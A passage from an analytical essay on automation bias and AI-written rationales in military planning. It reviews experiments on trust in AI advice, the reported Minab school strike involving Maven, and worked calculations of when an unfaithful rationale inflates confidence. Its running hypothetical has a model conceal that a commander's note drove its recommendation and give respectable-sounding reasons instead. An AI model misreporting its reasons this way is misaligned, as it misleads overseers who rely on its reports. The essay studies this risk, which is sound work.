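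The comparison between the services is persuasive but not conclusive. Patriot crews faced ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to deliberate, so the Army had a practical reason for its default. The Navy manual dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it may reflect what the Navy learned from the shootdown rather than how it trained crews beforehand.

### Nine thousand people and an aircraft

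*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how ordinary people use advice on a simple military task. The study surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person decided whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile, first in five practice rounds and then in ten rounds under time pressure.

In most of the ten rounds, the participant gave an answer and then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. They randomly made the advice right or wrong, then let the participant switch answers. They also measured each participant's knowledge of AI, experience with it, and familiarity with it from news and conversation. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant switched after receiving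 AI advice.

| Measure | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn connect this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If the pattern holds for military staffs, a short introductory course could make officers more reliant on AI.

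The evidence for the top end of the curve is weak because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. Switching is also not the same as automation bias, since a person who switches after good advice has used it well. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who relies on AI than of who relies on it too much. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would give 2.5, so many of them had good reason to defer to an adviser that the researchers described as thoroughly tested.

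### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. They describe the study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. It seems to be the closest published experiment to one with serving officers.

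In the five easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, compared with 9.0% for the public. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), which is sensible as long as the description is true. The description made little difference to the public.

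The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, and conclude that people underuse good advice more often than they follow bad advice. The 45% figure is doubtful because the analysis appears to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right, received correct advice and kept the same answer would count as having rejected it. Four of the nine conditions gave AI advice, so 236 cadets doing five rounds each should have received it about 524 times (236 × 5 × 4/9), which is close to the 516 rounds analyzed.

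The cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, which is encouraging, but military training may not be the reason. The cadets were much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%, although the researchers adjusted for this. They also took part three years later, after most people had gained experience with chatbots. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

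The task was also very different from planning. A cadet could check the AI's answer against the shape of a wing, but a commander choosing between two plans has no comparable way to check the AI's advice. The advice in the study came without reasons, so the result doesn't show what effect a persuasive rationale would have had. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also acknowledge that the study measured only errors of commission, because participants had no chance to notice something the adviser had missed.

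### The school in Minab

The most serious recent case may involve an error of omission. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other reports give slightly different figures. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours with the help of Palantir's Maven.

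O'Connor writes that US officials quoted in several press reports confirmed American involvement and blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Defense Department had not released its findings as of 26 November, so these accounts rely on officials' descriptions of an inquiry that outsiders cannot read. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds that cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm contributed. Its headline mentions only AI, although the article describes several causes.

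The most detailed account is a Chinese summary of American reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Years earlier, analysts had classified the site as military. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which directed the operation, reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

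If that account is right, some staff misunderstood what Maven did and took the lack of a warning as a sign that the data were sound. The traceable principle's requirement of "appropriate understanding" should cover that kind of mistake. An officer can know whether a program checks the age of its data without knowing how a neural network works.

But old data could have caused the strike without any automation bias. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. The evidence existed, but it may never have reached the people making the decision. The warnings that were reportedly ignored would be stronger evidence of automation bias if the findings show that these same people received them and trusted the software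 instead.

Speed may have made checking less likely. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, said that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged" and that AI can speed up that kind of error. Neither was describing evidence from the Minab inquiry.

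Reports also disagree about how much AI did. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site. If it did, an error of commission would be possible too. Retired general David Petraeus thinks a human made the final decision, but that would not rule out automation bias.

The language model's role is even less clear. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in selecting the school as a target. No public evidence shows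 that a model wrote a rationale for striking the school, or that anyone approved the strike because of one.

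## Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Explanations often lead people to accept more of an AI system's advice, but they help people reject wrong advice much less reliably. On law-school admission questions, explanations did both. On used-car prices and difficult science problems, people who read ordinary explanations accepted more right answers but caught few or no additional errors. The West Point cadets received advice without reasons, so the evidence on explanations comes from civilians, mostly students and paid online participants.

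### Measuring reliance

Overreliance means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Both terms describe what people do, which can differ from how much they trust the system. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A commander who distrusts a model may still approve its plan because the staff has no time to write another.

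Measuring appropriate reliance takes two numbers:

acceptance of right advice = right recommendations accepted ÷ all right recommendations

rejection of wrong advice = wrong recommendations rejected ÷ all wrong recommendations

Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations between two plans, and 80 of them are right. The results below are invented.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Good decisions |
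|---|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 56 of 80 (70%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 64 |
| **Explanation X** | 68 of 80 (85%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 76 |
| **Explanation Y** | 68 of 80 (85%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 73 |

Explanation X leaves the staff no better at catching errors and explanation Y makes it worse, but both lead to more good decisions. If the model is right with probability *p*, people accept right advice at rate *a* and reject wrong advice at rate *r*, then

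share of good decisions = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

When *p* is 80%, accepting advice more often raises the share of good decisions, even if people miss more errors. But at 40%, explanation Y would lower that share from 52% to 49%.

Accepting all 100 recommendations unread would produce 80 good decisions, more than in any row of the table. But the person approving the plan is there to catch the other 20, so a test of human oversight has to report separately how often people reject wrong recommendations. If a vendor advertised only the rise from 64 to 73 good decisions, the claim would be true but would hide the problem of people accepting wrong advice.

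### Findings up to 2022

Many early studies found that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study, people telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones were 51.1% accurate on their own and 74.6% accurate with the AI's help, while the AI alone was 87.0% accurate. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy.

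Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in a review or a short written argument about an LSAT question.

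The explanations were not significantly better than showing the AI's confidence alone. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, an explanation of the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, when the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most participants could spot those errors without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes taught them to rely on the AI less.

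Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tried making people think first, for example by having them answer before they saw the AI's advice. According to *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), such methods reduce overreliance but receive less favourable ratings from users.

Vasconcelos and colleagues then asked when reading an explanation is worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), 731 people across five experiments worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. Overreliance varied with the difficulty of the maze and the explanation, and with the pay for a right answer. They concluded that explanations can reduce overreliance if they make the AI's answer easier to check, and that some earlier explanations had failed because they did not make checking easier. For example, a line drawn through a maze is quick to trace,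 while a paragraph describing every turn may take as long to follow as the maze takes to solve.

### Law-school questions and visual puzzles

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) also used LSAT questions, but with a newer model. They gave 80 university students, split into four equal groups, ten questions each with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that six of the answers were right and four were wrong.

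| What students saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's explanations improved both measures, and the students who read them were the only group to beat the model's accuracy of 60%. But students with the best explanations still left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected. Correcting an answer was harder than rejecting it, because students also had to find the right one among the three remaining options.

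The gain in corrections is less certain than the gain in accuracy. Each group faced only 80 wrong answers, so the rise from 27.5% to 47.5% is a rise from 22 corrections to 38. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for corrections as for accuracy, so they probably copied one of the two by mistake.

These explanations also differed from a paragraph that argues for B, because the researchers had asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every answer option. A student could therefore read what the model wrote about the right answer even when it had chosen a different one.

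Cohen and colleagues found no sign that explanations helped students reject wrong advice on visual puzzles, where they inferred the missing picture in a pattern. Students who read explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 84.2% of its right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. Students who saw another model's probabilities corrected 37.5%. With 20 students in each group, this difference may be due to chance.

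In a smaller experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle first on their own, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and stayed about the same (48.8%) after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. A commander could likewise become more confident in plan B after reading the rationale without being more likely to be right.

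### Used-car prices

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and advice from GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw written explanations.

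The explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Good decisions still rose by about three percentage points because the AI was right three times out of four. Mishra and colleagues warn against reading this as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

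There is still a reasonable argument for such explanations. Participants who overrode the AI were wrong about twice as often as they were right, and the best-informed group made good decisions in 66.9% of cases, when following every recommendation would have given 75%. If a model plans better than the staff, a rationale that merely persuades the commander will improve decisions on average. But a commander seldom knows that the model plans better, because few operational models have had adequate validation.

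Half of the participants, some with explanations and some without, also saw two AI verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. When the two verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. People treated the agreement as confirmation, although the AI was right exactly as often when the verdicts agreed as when they conflicted. Showing conflicting verdicts had almost no effect on either rate.

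A rationale in which B is better on both supply and civilian risk might have a similar effect. The two reasons appear independent, but one model wrote both, and whatever biased its account of supply may also have biased its account of civilian risk.

### Five ways to present the same answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied 125 high-school graduates who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't verify the answer, a position that resembles a commander's. Each participant saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

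The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25 and showed each group something different along with the answer.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Rejected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 45.8% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 42.0% |
| The full chain of thought | 75.0% | 46.0% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 49.0% |
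| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 53.1% |

Only the one-sided argument made people reject fewer wrong answers than they did with no explanation. It is also the version closest to a rationale. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote it after R1 had answered, so it was a case for the answer rather than a record of how R1 reached it.

The full chain of thought made people accept many more right answers but hardly changed how often they rejected wrong ones. Arguments for and against the answer improved both rates. The summary also improved both slightly, according to Palod and colleagues' figures, although they write that only the arguments did. All these differences are uncertain because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the fall from 45.8% to 42.0% amounts to about four judgments.

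The study's main measure is the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

By this measure, people who saw no explanation did worst, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for the one-sided argument, 41.9% for the full chain of thought and 40.9% for arguments on both sides. The one-sided argument scored better than no explanation because it led people to accept a few more wrong answers but many more right ones. Palod and colleagues' results show the opposite of their claim that chains of thought and after-the-fact explanations increased false trust compared with no explanation.

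People were poor at judging which explanations contained information about the AI. In 83.0% of cases, they said the one-sided argument had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, the highest rate for any explanation. The actual chain of thought had the lowest rate, 56.5%. When people found a chain of thought helpful, they judged the AI's answer to be correct 86.7% of the time, although only half of the answers in the study were correct. A commander's sense of understanding the model is therefore weak evidence that its recommendation is good.

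### When the evidence is one click away

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants could check the AI's sources. They had up to five minutes to consider each of eight factual claims. Each claim came with an AI verdict, which was wrong half the time, and two source documents they could click to open. Participants then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research, which is close to the choice a commander has.

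Explanations did not significantly change how often people relied on the AI's right or wrong verdicts. People relied on right verdicts 72.8% of the time without an explanation and 76.1% of the time with one that justified the verdict. For wrong verdicts, the rates were 35.5% and 39.5%. When the explanation instead described the reasons for the AI's uncertainty, people relied on wrong verdicts 32.1% of the time, but this drop could also be due to chance.

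The explanations did change how much people checked. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened every source document they were offered, compared with 55% to 57% with one. The reduced checking did no measurable harm in this study, perhaps because the documents were short and most people still opened at least one. Less checking might matter more in a headquarters, where an officer satisfied with a paragraph about supply may not open the latest imagery.

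Easy access probably mattered too. Warren and colleagues note that people in earlier studies followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while sources made them less likely to accept wrong ones.

Conversation can make people check an assistant's answers less carefully, even when it gives no explanation. Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use an assistant for everyday choices such as renting an apartment, and planted violations of the stated requirements in some of its answers. When the assistant first asked about their preferences, people spent less time reviewing its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including flawed ones, although their general trust in it did not change. In a pilot test with 21 people,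 six noticed a broken requirement and only one noticed a factual error. A commander who has just answered a model's questions about priorities might assume that the plan stays within every limit in the order.

### Why the results differ

Part of the difference is whether an explanation contains anything the reader can check. An LSAT question includes all the information needed to answer it, so a student can compare each comment with the text. The used-car explanations described how the AI had read the listing, and Mishra and colleagues suggest that these explanations gave people no new evidence about whether the price was fair. This fits the maze experiments, where people overrelied less on the AI when checking was easier.

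A military rationale would usually contain some claims that are easy to check and some that aren't. An officer can check on a map whether plan B's supply line is shorter than plan A's, but has no quick way to check a claim that B "better balances risk and tempo". If B is easier to supply but A is still the better plan, confirming the supply claim may make the officer more confident in approving the wrong plan.

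Explanations also seem to help more when they cover the alternatives. People were better at rejecting wrong answers when ChatGPT-5 commented on every LSAT option, and when they saw arguments for and against the exam answers. Bansal and colleagues had less success with a version that gave arguments for a second answer when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve, possibly because they doubted the AI without knowing which answer was right.

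Cohen and colleagues suggest that the form of the task also matters, because a reader has to translate a verbal explanation of a visual pattern back into shapes. Planning involves both text and maps, so the LSAT result may apply better to comparing written orders than to comparing routes.

Knowing the subject seems to have a different effect from knowing AI. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who said they knew the answer to a problem judged the AI's answer correctly 80.0% of the time with no explanation and 63.6% with the full chain of thought. People who said they couldn't solve the problem judged correctly 46.7% of the time with no explanation and 58.9% with the full chain of thought. The groups are small, but an explanation may distract someone who could have judged the case without it.

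*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) compared people with and without AI experience. When participants had first answered correctly and the AI suggested a wrong answer, those without AI experience switched 73.3% of the time if they saw a text explanation. Those with experience switched most often when they saw a bar chart, 59.0% of the time. They were also slightly less likely than those without experience to switch when the AI was right and they were wrong (47.1% against 51.0%).

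Feedback may matter more than explanations. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments on how much people rely on an AI adviser over repeated conversations. Participants learned to discount a bad adviser only if the researchers told them the right answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Arguments for true answers were more persuasive than arguments for false ones only when people could talk with the adviser and were already confident of the true answer.

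Bansal and colleagues told participants after every question whether they had been right, while Mishra and colleagues gave no feedback. A commander's feedback is slow and incomplete, because the staff may eventually learn how the chosen course of action went but will never see how the alternative would have gone.

### Almost no one has varied faithfulness

Bansal, Cohen, Mishra, Palod, Warren and their colleagues all varied whether the AI's advice was right, but none of them set out to test whether it matters that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what drove the AI's answer. Bansal and colleagues came closest. In their review task, some participants saw highlights of the words that a standard technique had identified as driving the AI's answer, and others saw phrases that one of the researchers had chosen because they were convincing. People's accuracy did not differ significantly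 between the two, but the researchers were testing the quality of the explanations, not their faithfulness. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats usefulness, meaning whether an explanation helps people reach their goals, as separate from faithfulness and plausibility. The experiments above measure usefulness, so they can't show whether the explanations that misled people did so because they were unfaithful.

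Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, set out to vary how faithful the explanations were. Working at MIT Lincoln Laboratory under an Air Force contract, they asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a headline with a language model's help. The models justified their headlines in various ways, and the researchers had told them to make some of the explanations deliberately false. People trusted responses with false explanations as much as the others when they rated responses one at a time, but less when they ranked them side by side.

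That result is worrying for a commander, who normally sees one rationale at a time. But Sharma and colleagues measured self-reported trust, and headlines have no right answer to accept or reject. They also assumed that the models' ordinary explanations were faithful, which they acknowledge may not be true. People may have ranked the false explanations lower because they found them less convincing, without realizing they were false.

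*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) used three systems of different accuracy and varied how closely the explanations matched each system's workings. Poorly matched explanations lowered users' trust in the system of medium accuracy (about 76%), but closely matched ones did not. Accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did. So people can sometimes react to a bad explanation, at least when it conflicts with what they already expect of the system. A language model's rationale is less likely to create such a conflict, because it usually gives reasons the reader would expect.

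No published experiment seems to vary both the correctness of the advice and the faithfulness of a model-written explanation, then count how often people accept the advice. In an experiment based on the staff's choice, one group would read that supply and civilian risk favour B. Another would read the same paragraph and also learn that the model recommended A when the commander's note was absent. B would be the better plan in half of the cases. This would show whether knowing about the note helps people reject B when it is wrong, or only makes them more suspicious of B in every case.

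### From civilians to military staffs

Most of these participants could take their time. Mishra and colleagues made people spend at least 20 seconds on each listing, and five minutes was generous for Warren and colleagues' short documents. An officer in a fast operation would have less time and attention, and so would probably check less than these participants did and benefit less from an explanation that is useful only if someone checks it.

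Other differences could favour the military. Officers know their subject, and the West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than comparable civilians. Much more is at stake than a bonus of a few dollars, and in the maze experiments the reward for being right affected how much people over-relied. A plan also passes through several people, any of whom may object, although each may assume someone else has checked it.

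The experimental tasks are harder to compare with military planning, because every experiment on accepting and rejecting advice used questions with known correct answers, while staffs can't tell whether a plan was right until the operation is over, if then. Staffs that never learn which recommendations were wrong have little chance to get better at rejecting them.

Explanations will probably make commanders somewhat more willing to accept recommendations, since they had that effect in several quite different tasks, though not in Warren and colleagues' study. It is uncertain whether commanders will also reject fewer wrong recommendations, because the measured changes in rejection were mostly small and went in both directions. None of the percentages should be used to estimate the effect in a planning cell.

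A staff exercise could provide a better estimate. Its organisers could plant a wrong recommendation, such as a route over a bridge that recent imagery shows has collapsed, and compare how many staffs reject it with and without a rationale. They would need a separate test for the commander's note, because a staff that checked every reason in that rationale might find them all true.

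## When is an unfaithful rationale worse than none?

An unfaithful rationale is worse than none when it makes a commander more confident in a recommendation, or the staff less careful in checking it, than the rationale's contents justify. But it can be better than none if it contains facts that bear on the choice and someone checks them, because those facts are useful however the recommendation was produced.

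### An argument or a piece of evidence

A commander can read the paragraph on supply and civilian risk as an argument for B. The staff can compare its claims with maps, fuel tables and population estimates, and if the claims hold up, they count in B's favour. It makes no difference whether they moved the model, just as a mathematical proof is equally good if it arrives in an anonymous letter. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) expresses the idea as an equation:

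P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

Once a reader knows the whole argument, learning that an expert believes it adds nothing.

The commander can also read the paragraph as evidence of how the model decided, and infer that it weighed supply and civilian risk as a good planner would. That inference depends on the rationale being faithful. In the staff's case the inference is false, and checking the supply figures would not reveal this.

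*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it helps a person verify the answer. It gives the example of someone who guesses the solution to a problem and justifies it afterwards. The justification does not describe how the person found the answer, but it can still show that the answer is right.

Fok and Weld reviewed 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and people working with the AI did better than either did alone. In 21 others, the explanation did not allow verification and there was no such gain. The remaining three showed a gain, but people did just as well without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification. They judged that written arguments about law-school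 questions did not, but Cohen and colleagues' students later did well with explanations of that kind.

Those explanations covered every answer option, which may be why they helped. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that picks which of three maze exits has the shortest path. Drawing the path to one exit shows that a person can reach it, but not that the other two are further away. They expect people would need to see the shortest path to each exit to check the answer. Choosing between two courses of action requires the same kind of comparison.

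*The Bottom Line* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes another weakness of one-sided arguments. One of two boxes contains a diamond, and the owner of box B outbids the owner of box A to hire a clever arguer. The arguer first writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page, then fills the space above with signs that favour B and leaves out those that favour A. The signs may be real, so a listener who didn't know about them has learned something, but the written conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more.

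A rationale written after the recommendation is a lot like that page. The comparison is a little unfair, because the model's recommendation may well depend on the facts of the case, and the model may have a good record. But that record already gives the commander a reason to take B seriously, and the rationale does not add a second reason merely by being well written. The commander can use the facts in it but should not assume that they are a balanced selection.

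### How a convincing rationale can inflate confidence

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 80% of a model's recommendations are sound, meaning that they pick the better plan. The commander knows this figure. The commander also believes that convincing rationales accompany 90% of sound recommendations but only 30% of unsound ones. A convincing rationale should then raise the commander's confidence:

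P(sound | convincing) = (0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.72 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 92%

But suppose the model is just as good at defending its mistakes, and writes convincing rationales for 90% of its unsound recommendations too:

P(sound | convincing) = (0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.72 ÷ 0.90 = 80%

The commander's confidence should not have moved. The table shows the same figures for 100 recommendations.

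| | Sound | Unsound | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Convincing rationale, as the commander believes** | 72 | 6 | 92% |
| **Convincing rationale, in fact** | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| **Unconvincing rationale, as the commander believes** | 8 | 14 | 36% |
| **Unconvincing rationale, in fact** | 8 | 2 | 80% |

Of the 90 recommendations with convincing rationales, the commander would expect about seven to be unsound, but 18 are. The commander would also be too suspicious of the ten with poor rationales. If the commander orders a second review whenever their confidence in a recommendation is below 90%, the rationales would reduce the number of second reviews from 100 to ten.

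The commander's figure of 30% would be about right if the rationale revealed the problem in most unsound cases, for example by admitting that the commander's note had tipped the answer. An unfaithful rationale gives respectable reasons instead, which pushes the figure up toward 90%. Even a faithful rationale doesn't guarantee a low figure, though. If a decision is based on an outdated road survey, a true account of it will still convince anyone who doesn't know the survey's age.

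The example assumes a commander who is right about the 80%, sorts rationales only into convincing and unconvincing, and does not check what they say. The second set of rates is also an extreme case. If convincing rationales accompanied 60% of unsound recommendations, a convincing rationale would justify raising confidence to about 86%. A commander who knew the true rates could ignore how convincing the rationale was, so the harm comes from a mistaken belief about what good prose indicates.

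In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in the models' answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study tested older models such as GPT-3.5.

### When reading replaces checking

A rationale can also do harm by taking the place of better safeguards. Suppose someone on the staff checks recommendations independently, for example by comparing A and B from the original figures. Three shares, again invented, determine how many unsound recommendations get through:

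- *c* is the share of unsound recommendations that the independent check catches.
- *s* is the share of checks that the staff skips because it has a rationale to read.
- *d* is the share of unsound recommendations that reading the rationale exposes.

Without a rationale, the share of unsound recommendations that pass is

1 − *c*

With one, the staff makes only 1 − *s* of the checks, and the reader has a chance to catch whatever those checks miss:

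(1 − *d*) × (1 − *c*(1 − *s*))

If a check catches 60% of unsound recommendations, 40% pass when there is no rationale. If staff skip half of the checks when they have a rationale, and the rationale reveals none of the errors, 70% pass. When readers can spot a fraction *d* of unsound recommendations from the rationale alone, the share that passes is (1 − *d*) × 0.7. The rationale reduces the number of errors only if this share is below 0.4, which requires *d* to be more than about 0.43.

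The general break-even point is *d* = *cs* ÷ (1 − *c* + *cs*). The table gives it for other values.

| | Staff skips 10% of checks | Staff skips 25% | Staff skips 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Check catches 30%** | 4% | 10% | 18% |
| **Check catches 60%** | 13% | 27% | 43% |
| **Check catches 90%** | 47% | 69% | 82% |

An unfaithful rationale is most likely to do harm in a headquarters that already checks well, because each check the staff skips would have been more likely to catch an error. If the staff has no other check, or still makes every check (*s* = 0), a rationale that exposes even a few bad recommendations is an improvement.

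The value of *d* depends on what went wrong. Reading the paragraph about supply and civilian risk would not expose the note's influence, so for that kind of error *d* is close to zero and every skipped check is a loss. But an unfaithful rationale can still expose other errors, such as a route over a collapsed bridge, even if the bridge had nothing to do with the model's choice.

The calculation assumes that the staff skips checks at random, rather than only those least likely to find anything, and that a reader who finds a flaw acts on it. It counts only unsound recommendations that pass, so it ignores sound ones that the staff wrongly rejects and any good use of the time saved. It also assumes that reading and checking catch errors independently, which may overstate the rationale's benefit. If reading exposed only errors that the check would also have caught, then with *c* at 0.6 and *s*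 at 0.5 the rationale could at best break even, and only if reading caught all of those errors.

Nobody seems to have measured all three shares in a military staff. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, explanations cut the share of people who opened every source by about a third, which gives a rough idea of *s*. With that estimate and a check that catches 60%, the break-even point would be about 33%. Readers might catch that share of arithmetic mistakes or invented rules, but it seems unlikely that they would catch as many of the influences that the rationale omits.

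### Staff officers also misreport their reasons

One could object that commanders have always worked with unfaithful rationales, because people write them too. The best-known evidence is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. They chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave the pair's position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

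In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", which were meant to prompt the answer "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Eight such cues doubled the rate of the intended answers from 10% to 20% on average. The students remembered the word pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand or that they liked the box.

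Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a choice often don't observe its cause. They infer a plausible cause, and are right when it happens to be the real one. A language model writes a rationale in much the same way. If commanders can rely on such explanations from their officers, requiring more of software may seem unfair.

Newer work suggests that people understand their own choices better than earlier studies indicated. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between rental homes or films, then reported how much each of nine attributes had counted. The average correlation between the reported weights and those recovered from the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Other people, paid to infer the weights from someone else's choices, did worse.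 The researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they chose, so an officer may report less accurately after a long night of planning.

These figures still don't show a clear advantage for people over models. In a similar test by Plunkett and colleagues, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.54, close to the figure for films. The experiments differ too much for a close comparison, but it would be hard to argue from these figures that officers know their own reasons and models don't.

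A better reply is that a commander can question officers and hold them responsible. Questioning has limits, as the stocking study shows, because people can sincerely deny an influence they never noticed. But Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report an influence accurately when it is noticeable and a plausible cause of their choice, and a note about the commander's preference is both. An officer who followed the note would probably know it, so leaving it out of the rationale would be closer to dishonesty than to ignorance.

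The commander can ask that officer, "Would you still recommend B if I had said nothing?" They can also put the same question to a colleague who worked on the plan, and remember the answers next time. A model's answer to the question is more generated text, and the model faces no penalty if it is false, whereas an officer who lies risks their career. Hundreds of staffs may also use the same model, so one hidden bias could affect them all, while officers' habits vary.

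Software is easier to check than a human adviser in one respect. Staff can delete a note from a prompt and rerun it to see whether the recommendation changes, which they can't do with an officer who remembers a remark from a meeting. Commanders will lose this advantage if they treat the model's explanation as they would a trusted major's advice.

### Handlers instead of explanations

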